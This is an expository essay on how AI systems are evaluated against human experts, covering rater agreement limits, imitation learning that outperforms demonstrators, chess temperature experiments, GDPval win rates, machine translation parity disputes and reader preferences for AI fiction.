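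Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors the model shares with people. Passing also means little when people barely agree with each other. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

A model can also match a pool of raters overall while misrepresenting some of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when tested against all the raters together. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. For studies of how opinions differ, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model also fails if it makes a panel agree too much.

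### What imperfect labels can certify

Even where correct answers exist, a system's score against human labels may be a poor measure of its accuracy. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a task with two possible answers and human labels that are correct 90 per cent of the time. A system that scores 90 per cent against those labels might be perfect, losing points only where the labels are wrong, or it might be right only 80 per cent of the time.

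| Out of 100 items | Perfect system | System that shares the raters' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a correct label | 90 | 80 |
| Matches a wrong label | 0 | 10 |
| Score against the labels | 90% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 80% |

We need to know whether the system makes the *same* mistakes as the raters, and we can't learn this from the labels. Knowing exactly how often the raters are wrong doesn't help, since the labels are equally accurate in both columns.

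Resnick and colleagues describe a method from 2003, by Lam and Stork, that fills the gap by assuming the system's errors are independent of the raters'. In this example, a system with accuracy a would then score 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), so a score of 82 per cent would imply a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and a score of 90 per cent would imply perfection. But a system trained on human labels can learn human mistakes. If it scored 95 per cent, it must have learned some of them, because only 90 per cent of the labels are correct. Its true accuracy could then be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent.

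*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) addresses the same problem using an upper bound on the raters' average accuracy and a lower bound on the system's accuracy. If the system's lower bound is above the raters' upper bound, the system is more accurate than the average rater, even though nobody has seen the correct answers.

How often raters agree limits how often they can be right. Suppose two raters are each right with probability a, and one being right makes it no less likely that the other is. Then both are right at least a² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so their rate of agreement is at least a², and a is at most the square root of that rate. Two such raters who agree on 64 per cent of items can each be right on at most 80 per cent.

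The floor on the system's accuracy is the rate at which it matches the raters' combined answer. This floor holds if, when the combined answer is wrong, the system is right at least as often as it repeats the mistake. A system that matched the combined answer 85 per cent of the time would then be at least 85 per cent accurate, which is above the raters' ceiling of 80 per cent.

The assumption behind the ceiling is mild, since some items are easier than others and people tend to get the same ones right. Errors that the raters share also make them agree more, which raises the ceiling and makes the certificate harder to obtain. Errors that the *system* shares with the raters raise its apparent floor, which makes the certificate easier to obtain. The floor requires less than the full independence that Lam and Stork assume. On a two-answer task, the system needs to be right on only half of the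 items that the raters get wrong. The 80-per-cent system in the table is right on none of them, so its apparent floor of 90 would be false.

Checking this requirement takes correct answers for at least some items. A radiologist can get them from biopsies on a sample of scans. Moral verdicts have no equivalent test, so an evaluator has to assume that correct verdicts exist and that the system avoids enough of the raters' mistakes about them. That comes close to assuming that the system has better moral judgement than the people it learned from, which is what the certificate was supposed to establish.

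### Predicting the panel

A result from the speaking study helps show what such systems are better at. Besides fluency, the raters scored each speech on criteria such as logicality. Uehara compared these scores with five measures taken from the recording without the language model. Four concern timing and the fifth is the speech-recognition software's confidence in its transcription, so none of them measures whether an argument makes sense. They still correlated with the consensus on logicality at 0.69, while the average trained rater's correlation with the consensus was no higher than 0.62 on any of the ten criteria.

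A measure of little more than timing, which nobody would use to judge an argument, predicted the panel's opinion of the speakers' logic better than the average trained rater did. It could do so because learners who speak smoothly tend to get higher marks for everything. When Uehara controlled for each speech's overall score, the measure's correlation with logicality fell to −0.17.

In all these comparisons, the system predicts the group's view better than each expert does. That ability is a kind of expertise in domains where the group's view is the standard. Fluency is close to being such a domain, because the archive's ratings concern how well someone communicates, and if eighty trained listeners find a speaker easy to follow, there is little they could be wrong about. But a critic who argues that the profession has misjudged a novel is making a claim about the novel, and predicting the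 profession's verdict more accurately than she does doesn't show that she is wrong.

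## What imitating many disagreeing experts produces

A system trained on the work of many experts learns how often they make each choice. If seven in ten copy-editors would cut a certain adverb and three would keep it, the training penalty is lowest when the system gives cutting a probability of 70 per cent. For k experts who contribute equally, with fᵢ(y | x) as the probability that expert i responds to input x with output y, the ideal imitator learns the average:

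f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

The system's output depends on how its users draw from this distribution. If they sample at random in proportion to the probabilities, the system cuts the adverb seven times in ten, but if they always take the most probable output, it cuts it every time.

A prompt can also steer a model that imitates many experts towards one expert's style. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that accepts instructions to play like a named person. For all ten current players in the test, the model matched the player's own moves better when given the right name than when given a wrong one.

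This works only if the training data identify who did what. In the experiments reported in *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026), models trained without source labels produced expert behaviour about as often as it appeared in the data, whether or not they were prompted for it. Models trained with labels and prompted for the expert produced optimal behaviour 30 per cent of the time, even when only 0.5 per cent of the data came from experts alone. Those labels were correct by design, whereas a label on a real book review can give the critic's name and reputation but not whether the critic was right.

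### Ways past the demonstrators

Zhang and colleagues proved that drawing at random from the mixture never beats the best expert. The mixture's average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so if five experts are right 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent of the time, the system is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as an expert chosen at random. This is below the level implied by the ceiling argument if "expert level" means the level of the best expert.

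The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question and that users sample from the mixture unchanged. Neither is usually true of language models. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Tom Cunningham, 2023) lists five ways an imitator could outperform the people it imitates. It could average out their random errors, answer each question like a specialist, interpolate between what different people know, start from better assumptions than people do, or use their tacit knowledge.

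### Cancelling independent errors

In the earlier voting example, five experts who were each right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors, reached 84 per cent by majority. That figure is the chance that three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three experts are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. With 25 such experts, the majority would be right 98 per cent of the time.

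Shared errors shrink this gain. Suppose the profession has a misconception that affects a fifth of the questions. Each expert is right on only 10 per cent of those but on 85 per cent of the rest, which still comes to 70 per cent overall.

| | Each expert | Majority of five | Majority of a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, all questions | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Shared misconception, affected questions | 10% | 0.9% | 0% |
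| Shared misconception, other questions | 85% | 97% | 100% |
| Shared misconception, all questions | 70% | 78% | 80% |

The gain from voting falls from 14 points to eight, and adding experts cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80 per cent. On questions where the experts share a misconception, voting lowers accuracy because the majority outvotes the one expert in ten who is right. Critics who trained in the same departments and read the same reviews may well share misconceptions, and without an answer key nobody can tell which questions are affected.

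Giving less weight to unreliable annotators helps only partly. *REALM* (2026) presents a method that estimates each annotator's reliability during training. The method did better than ordinary training on noisy labels, but its advantage was smallest when the noise was systematic. A method that infers reliability from the labels alone may also classify a perceptive dissenter as careless.

### The chess experiments

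Users can get something like a majority vote from a language model, without collecting any votes, by lowering its temperature setting. At temperature τ, the system raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three of five experts favour one answer and two favour another, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the more popular answer gets 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent, and at 0.1 it gets 98 per cent.

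Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time and were not given ratings or board positions. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

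At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The first model was about 500 points stronger than the best players it was trained on, though 1,500 is still a modest rating. Both models needed a low temperature to outperform the players they imitated. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them at any temperature.

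The gains came mainly from a small share of positions. According to Stockfish's evaluation, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually choose sensible moves but blunder in different ways, so choosing the most common move avoids most blunders.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data were less diverse. In common positions, moves varied most among players rated up to 1,000, less among those rated up to 1,300, and least among those rated up to 1,500. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1,500 doesn't resemble a stronger player in the same way. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets, and varied moves are not quite the same as independent errors.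 The researchers also cautioned that they had shown "just denoising of errors" and had no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

Ratings and an engine showed that the model had improved. An observer who saw only the moves could have told only that a low temperature made the model more predictable. A low temperature would also make a model that imitates literary critics more predictable, but there would be no ratings to show whether its verdicts had improved.

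### Later tests of error cancelling

Abreu and colleagues ran the experiment with facts instead of chess. They invented a large network of people, places and relations, so that no model could have seen the facts before, and created simulated experts who each believed a mix of true and false claims. When 100 experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. About 20 experts gave the correct answer to each question, which made it the most common answer, though not a majority, because the other 80 spread their mistakes across many wrong answers.

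Errors are harder to cancel out when each step of a task depends on the one before. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned to add 31 numbers in modular arithmetic. The demonstrator had a 20 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and everything after its first mistake was random. Models trained by standard imitation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the demonstrator, while those trained with methods designed for noise reached perfect accuracy. If the working takes 31 steps, only about one demonstration in a thousand is free of mistakes, so the later steps provide very little to learn from. A long legal argument has a similar structure, since one mistake can undermine everything that depends on it.

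Diversity can also slow learning. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), models needed more training steps when the demonstrations reached the answer in many equally correct ways than when they all reached it the same way.

### Pooling what different people know

Averaging doesn't help when most people share a misconception, but a system can still do well if the people who know better do most of the writing. Cunningham points out that people tend to write about what they know, so a model asked about insects answers like an entomologist. It also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. He argues that if people wrote just as much about subjects outside their expertise, the model's answers would move closer to the average of everyone's opinions and be worse than each specialist's in their own field.

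Abreu and colleagues found the same pattern. Even when each simulated expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, a model could become almost perfectly accurate given enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other subjects. In literary criticism, a system can benefit from scholars who stick to their own period, but the people who write most about a novel may be its admirers.

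A model may also answer questions that none of its sources could. Cunningham shows this with a small linear model, which a farming example can illustrate. One farmer harvests 10 tonnes with both irrigation and fertiliser, and 7 with fertiliser alone. Another harvests 10 tonnes with both, and 6 with irrigation alone. If the two effects add up, irrigation adds 3 tonnes and fertiliser 4, so a field with neither should yield 3. A system trained on both farmers' records could work this out, but neither farmer's records are enough on their own.

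Real models do poorly at this kind of combination. In a further experiment, Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that required one fact from each of two experts, such as who wrote an invented book and where that author was born. The model answered 34 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for guessing from patterns in the data. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60 per cent correctly.

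A system could combine one scholar's knowledge of a poet's Latin sources with another's knowledge of the manuscripts. Scholars can check both kinds of facts, so they could confirm the gain in knowledge even without an outcome measure for criticism. But the system's reading of a poem would not necessarily be better.

Cunningham also compares several meanings of "superhuman". He thinks a system could be more accurate than a typical person, the average of a crowd's answers, or the best individual by cancelling noise and combining specialities. To beat whoever is best on each question, it would need interpolation, better starting assumptions or tacit knowledge. All these comparisons measure distance from a correct answer, so they apply to a field like criticism only if its questions have correct answers.

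### When experts have different standards

Experts who apply different standards are not all aiming at the same answer, and the most common choice may be a compromise that none of them would defend. Suppose three medical editors, Finch, Grant and Hale, each revise a leaflet about heart disease.

| | Reader | Term | Definition included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch | Doctors | Myocardial infarction | No |
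| Grant | Patients | Myocardial infarction | Yes |
| Hale | Patients | Heart attack | No |
| Commonest choice | Patients | Myocardial infarction | No |

Finch's readers already know the term. Grant wants patients to understand a phrase they will see in hospital letters, and Hale prefers words that need no explanation. All three approaches make sense, but taking the most common choice in each column produces a leaflet that gives patients a technical term without explaining it, which all three editors would reject.

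A good language model might avoid this bad compromise, because it chooses each word based on what it has already written. Once it had addressed patients, it could continue as either Grant or Hale would. The compromise is more likely when a system treats the choices separately, like a style guide compiled by vote or a scoring scheme that rates each feature on its own.

Even a coherent result would only be the most popular style. A majority vote on a factual question becomes more likely to be right as more people with independent errors take part, but polling more editors on whether to write like Grant or Hale only gives a more accurate estimate of which style editors prefer.

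A model that imitates one editor at a time avoids a compromise between disagreeing editors, and it can still improve on that editor's work by the editor's own standard. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model imitating a single expert can outperform that expert when sampled at a low temperature, if the expert's mistakes are random.

### Producing and recognising good work

A system trained on experts' preferences is limited by what they can recognise rather than what they can produce. Cunningham attributes this gap to tacit knowledge. An editor may know at once which of two opening paragraphs is better, yet be unable to write one as good or explain the choice. A system that learns to predict the editor's choices can search through far more paragraphs than the editor could write, looking for one the editor would rate highly.

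The gain depends on how well the editor can judge the drafts. If the quality of a system's drafts is normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the system's mean. An editor whose ratings correlate with quality at 0.7 would pick drafts that average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean (0.7 × 1.87). If the ratings didn't correlate with quality, the editor would gain nothing from any number of drafts.

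Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that such training gives the strongest results when it uses a reward model, a separate model of the experts' preferences, even though passing data through that model can only lose information. The explanation they found best supported is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. The reward model is then easy to learn, and it narrows the search to systems that would score well under a simple reward model.

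Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings over human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. He warns that the raters had explicit criteria, while the human writers may have been aiming at something else. The example doesn't settle what such preferences prove, but it shows how a system could outperform the writers in its data without new information about the world.

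The limit also depends on whose judgements the system learns from. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the judgements of 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. When the AI systems worked from prompts and examples alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the others favoured the AI writing for its quality. A system rewarded by one group would learn to write differently from one rewarded by the other.

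### Learning from poems without preferences

Collecting expert preferences is expensive. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tried to learn a judge from expert work alone. Their method uses one language model as both writer and critic. The writer answers a prompt, and the critic tries to pick out an expert's answer from the pair or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for choosing correctly, the writer earns one for fooling the critic, and both earn a partial reward for a tie.

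The researchers first tested the method on tasks where a program could check the answers. In one, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. With a learned critic supplying the reward, it solved 54.4 per cent of these puzzles, nearly as many as the 57.7 per cent it solved when the checking program supplied the reward. After ordinary supervised imitation, it solved 40.7 per cent.

For poetry, Cai and colleagues used about 40,000 English-language poems from the Poetry Foundation, an American literary organisation. GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each poem, and the original poem served as the expert's answer. The researchers kept 256 poems for testing. In each pair, GPT-5 then judged whether the model's poem or the original was better.

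| Model size | Win rate after supervised imitation | Win rate with the learned critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% |

GPT-5 preferred the largest model's poem in 64 of 256 comparisons, up from 15 with ordinary imitation. This is a large improvement, but it is still only a quarter of the comparisons. No poets or critics judged the poems, so the results measure only GPT-5's preferences. GPT-5 may be biased towards machine-written verse, or it may have recognised some of the published originals.

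The method also still trains the model to imitate. The critic has to identify the expert's poem, which need not be the better one. If the model wrote a better but recognisably different poem, the critic could identify the original and the model would get no reward.

Cai and colleagues also used the critic to choose the best of several answers in a knockout tournament. For the largest model, this raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 57.5 to 68.4 per cent, but left the win rate in poetry at 25.0 per cent. The poems the critic rated most expert-like may not have been the ones GPT-5 rated best, or the model's poems may all have been about equally good.

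Training was less stable on poetry than on mathematics. The poetry rewards rose and fell as the writer and critic adapted to each other. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of this instability may reflect the existence of several equally valid poetic styles. The collection contains poets with very different standards, so the critic has to learn to recognize more than one kind of expert poem.

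## What a win over experts in blind comparison shows

When nobody can score a piece of work, an evaluator can still compare two pieces and judge which is better. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 compare poems this way. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked working professionals to compare legal documents, spreadsheets, slides and other office work. They built the test at OpenAI, which now cites its results as evidence that AI models match human experts.

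### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, editors, journalists, nurses and concierges.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work a human expert produced. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated procedure for the rest of the concierge team to follow when booking guest houses. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

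For the main results, the researchers used 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Graders from the same occupation saw the request, the files and the unlabeled deliverables, ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, which makes 1,980 grades per model. But those grades compare the model with only 220 pieces of human work, so a claim that it beats editors, or lawyers, rests on five pieces from that occupation.

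Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with graders rating 47.6 per cent of its deliverables as good as or better than the human's. Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 Thinking was the first model to match or beat human experts on clearly specified tasks. In the *GDPval* poster that Patwardhan and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, the top model won or tied roughly 74 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists even higher scores.

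| Model | Score reported in | GDPval score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3 per cent, slightly below the ordinary version, so gaps of two or three points may not mean much. OpenAI published no GDPval result for its later flagship, GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report.

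### What 50 per cent means

The ICLR poster labels 50 per cent as the parity line, but the scores it compares with that line include ties. If two equally good performers tie on a fifth of their comparisons and split the rest evenly, each wins 40 per cent and ties 20 per cent, so each scores 60 per cent. A model with 35 wins, 15 ties and 50 losses in every hundred comparisons would be on the parity line despite losing far more often than it won. Counting each tie as half a win would be fairer. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports wins alone as well as wins plus ties, so readers can work out the difference.

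Even a model that truly reaches parity has only matched the deliverable that came with the task. This is close to the randomly drawn expert baseline, although the people who produced the tasks were a strong group. They had to pass an interview and a quiz, and the researchers accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each deliverable is still one person's attempt. If five equally qualified lawyers had each drafted the same document, an equally good model would beat any given draft half the time. It would beat all five only one time in six, because each of the six drafts would be equally likely to be the best.

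Even with a score of about 85 per cent, a model can win most of its comparisons with single experts and still usually lose to the strongest member of a small team, like the system in the earlier normal-distribution example. But GDPval scores can't be converted directly to the scale used in that example, because they include ties and graders make mistakes.

A win rate also doesn't measure how badly a model loses. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review a sample of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 per cent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 per cent that were "catastrophic", which covered failures such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. A company that has to pay for catastrophic failures would want to know how often they happen before it looked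 at the win rate.

### How high a win rate can go

Graders who assessed the same work agreed 71 per cent of the time. Agreement this low limits how often any performer can have won.

Ignore ties for now, and let q be the share of graders who would prefer the model's work in a given comparison. Two graders picked at random agree if both prefer the model or both prefer the human, so the probability that they agree is

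q² + (1 − q)²

If q is the same in every comparison and graders agree 71 per cent of the time, this has to equal 0.71. The larger solution is

q = (1 + √0.42) / 2 ≈ 0.82

So the model wins about 82 per cent of individual grades. If it won more, the graders would have to agree more often, because more of them would be choosing the model.

Letting q vary between comparisons can't raise the limit. The probability of agreement equals ½ + ½(2q − 1)², so average agreement of 0.71 means that (2q − 1)² averages 0.42. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so 2q − 1 averages at most √0.42, and q averages at most 0.82. Uneven results usually lower the figure. For example, if all graders prefer the model in 42 per cent of comparisons and split evenly in the rest, they agree 71 per cent of the time, but the model wins only 71 per cent of the grades.

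GDPval allows ties, so the limit depends on how the researchers counted them. In the paper's appendix, a grade is 1 if the grader prefers the model, 0 if the grader prefers the human and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between grades H₁ and H₂ is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one grader calls a win and another calls a tie, that therefore counts as half an agreement. On this definition, human graders agreed 70.8 per cent of the time. The 82 per cent limit still holds for wins alone and for wins with ties counted as half, but not for wins plus ties, the figure OpenAI usually reports. For example, if graders preferred the model 50 per cent of the time, called a tie 46 per cent of the time and preferred the human 4 per cent of the time, they would agree about 71 per cent of the time, and the model would score 96 per cent on wins plus ties.

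GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 per cent is therefore consistent with the 2025 level of agreement. It also comes from different comparisons, which may have had a different level of agreement. The limit applies only to the set of grades it was calculated from, and a model whose work every grader preferred would produce complete agreement and win every time. Agreement can also be above the average of 71 per cent for a weak model. GPT-4o won 12.5 per cent of its comparisons, so without ties its graders must have agreed at least 78 per cent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from the human's. If agreement about the strongest models was below average, the limit for them was below 82 per cent.

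The limit applies to individual grades. Majority votes would inflate the figure, as in the earlier short-story example. If 82 per cent of graders preferred the model in each comparison, it would win about 91 per cent of majority votes among three graders.

The level of agreement between graders also helps to interpret a score near 50. If every comparison were a toss-up, graders would agree only half the time. If a model won half its grades and graders agreed 71 per cent of the time, 82 per cent of graders might prefer the model on half the tasks and 18 per cent on the other half. An employer who took "parity" to mean that the model and the expert were interchangeable would then be wrong, because most graders would favour the same one on nearly every task.

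### Formatting and recognisable style

The model with the highest score in the first results was much weaker when its work contained only text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives these win rates from a chart in the paper:

| Format of the deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
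| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also had win rates of 46 per cent on PDFs and 48 per cent on PowerPoint files. The Decoder suggests that layout and visual design probably influenced the graders, so neat formatting won comparisons even when the content was no better. This would fit Patwardhan and colleagues' finding that Claude stood out for aesthetics and GPT-5 for accuracy. But they also point out that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work. Someone would have to put the same content into several formats to separate the two explanations.

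Formatting can change the scores. GPT-5 often produced PDFs with black squares in place of characters, and its slides had serious layout faults. When the researchers added general instructions to check the files and avoid unusual characters, the squares disappeared and the win rate rose by about five percentage points. Clients have good reason to care about black squares in a report, but the gain from removing them is very weak evidence of whether GPT-5 understands finance or law.

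The comparisons may also not have been fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the filenames but left style and content alone, and they concede that graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who dislikes AI writing could mark such work down, while one who expects machines to be accurate could give it too much credit. We can't tell from the published win rates which effect was larger. Asking graders to guess the source after each comparison would at least show how often they could identify it.

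The graders' written explanations are some protection against this. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted them and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently didn't supply a file they had promised. Another person can check whether a file is missing, so many of these grades don't depend on taste. They are good evidence of who did the job properly, but weaker evidence of who has better judgement when both sides did.

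### Changing the grader

The second look at GPT-5's losses also shows that results depend on who grades. In 23 per cent of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's, even though the new and original experts both came from the relevant occupation and saw the same files. Nobody re-examined GPT-5's wins in this way, and some of them would presumably have become losses.

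Replacing the human grader with a model also changes the results. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automatic grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with human graders 65.7 per cent of the time, about five percentage points less than human graders agreed with each other. It agreed with them least on work by strong OpenAI models. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own output, and they still recommend human grading.

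Machine translation has a longer history of results that changed when different people did the grading. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored translations of news stories one sentence at a time, and the system's scores were not statistically significantly different from the human translators' scores.

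Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested the claim the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They had professional translators compare the human and machine versions, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as whole documents. The translators judged adequacy (how well the English conveyed the Chinese) and fluency (how well it read as English).

| | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
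|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The machine translations had a small lead in adequacy on single sentences, though this could have been chance. The human translations won on whole documents. A translated sentence can be reasonable on its own and still call a company by a different name than the sentence before it did. Even expert graders can't notice this if they see only one sentence.

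Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way found two more problems in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also from 2018. Half of the "Chinese" test material had been translated into Chinese from English, which tends to make text simpler and easier to translate back. When they used only material originally written in Chinese, the evidence for parity disappeared. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than bilingual people who were not translators did, and saw a clearer difference between human and machine translations.

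Three years later, Freitag and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took the leading systems from WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, and had professional translators mark individual errors with the whole document in view. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the crowdworkers who had graded the competition, and they clearly preferred the human translations.

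These reanalyses didn't show that machines could never match translators, and the systems of 2018 are long out of date. The field has since changed how it runs its tests. WMT now uses professional annotators and documents of several paragraphs. Its organisers subtitled their 2024 findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* and their 2025 findings *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. They chose harder texts for the 2025 competition because a test on which every system does well can't show how any of them compares with a good translator.

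GDPval avoids the main faults of the 2018 test because its graders work in the occupation and see the complete deliverable. But errors are easier to demonstrate in translation than in much professional writing. A professional translator who objects to the machine's version can usually point to the mistranslated word, and a crowdworker who reads Chinese can see that she is right. This is a good reason to trust the professionals' verdict over the crowdworkers'. When graders can't point to such errors, it is harder to say why one group's preference should count for more.

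### Expert and lay readers of fiction

In creative writing, the two groups can disagree without either having made a visible mistake. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, people with postgraduate training in creative writing competed with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the excerpts in pairs, without knowing who had written them, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

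The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, below 1 means they preferred the human writers, and above 1 means they preferred the AI.

| | Trained readers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, AI working from prompts and examples | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Quality, AI fine-tuned on the author's books | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Style, AI working from prompts and examples | 0.16 | 1.06 |
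| Style, AI fine-tuned on the author's books | 8.16 | 16.65 |

In the first row, the winner depends on which readers judge. An evaluator could have reported that AI writes worse than trained writers or that it writes better, and either finding would have reflected real preferences in a blind test.

Fine-tuning ChatGPT on an author's complete works brought the two groups' preferences closer together, and both groups then preferred the AI. It also removed many habits that mark AI prose, such as frequent clichés. Detection software flagged 97 per cent of the excerpts produced by prompting alone as machine-written, but 3 per cent of those from the fine-tuned models. The trained readers may have disliked the clichés as bad writing, or they may have reacted to them as signs of AI. Preferences would change under either explanation once the clichés were gone, so the reversal doesn't show which is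 correct.

The excerpts were also short imitations. A reader's preference for a 450-word passage in a novelist's style doesn't show who could write a whole novel. The human competitors were trained writers imitating the 50 authors, so even the trained readers' preference for the fine-tuned AI shows only that it beat skilled imitators, not the authors.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno looked for the source of such disagreements in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025). They combined five existing datasets containing 1,471 stories and the judgements of 101 readers, including critics, students and members of the public. They measured 17 features of each story's text, such as coherence and sentence length, and worked out which ones best predicted each reader's preferences.

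The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, responded to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how a story develops its themes, varies its rhetoric and changes its emotional tone. Marco and colleagues conclude that earlier studies of AI fiction contradicted each other largely because their readers wanted different things.

This looks like the disagreement between the lawyer who values brevity and the one who values completeness. A win rate averaged over both groups would depend on how many of each the evaluator recruited. If the groups were the same size, a story that 80 per cent of non-experts and 30 per cent of experts preferred would win 55 per cent of the grades. With nine non-experts for every expert, it would win 75 per cent. The study can't show whose standard is better, because it has nothing to check the readers' preferences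 against.

### When winning the comparison is the job

There is still a good case for taking preference tests at face value. A speechwriter's job is to write a speech that the client likes and the audience responds to. If people who commission or write speeches for a living read pairs of drafts without knowing their source and reliably choose the machine's, then the machine has done that job better. Anyone who thinks the losing drafts were better needs to explain what those readers missed. Without an explanation, they are only expressing a preference for a different group of readers.

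The defence works best when the graders are the people the work is for. GDPval's graders are peers of the people who produced the work, which is reasonable for a legal document that other lawyers will read, but less obviously so for a leaflet, where patients' understanding matters more than other nurses' approval. The golf-club procedure has a rough outcome measure, because the club could count how many bookings the concierges got wrong after following it, but GDPval's graders could judge only the document.

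Graders also judge the work before it has been used. A grader's first assessment of a given task took 109 minutes on average, while the work took an expert 404 minutes. That is long by the standards of AI evaluation and probably longer than many clients spend. But even a careful reader may miss a badly drafted contract clause that causes trouble only when the parties fall out. The grader's preference is therefore a prediction about how the work will turn out, and later results sometimes prove such predictions wrong.

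Most professional jobs also include deciding what to produce. GDPval's requests supply the full context, and each model gets one attempt without a chance to ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues tried a version with prompts less than half as long, which left out details like where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

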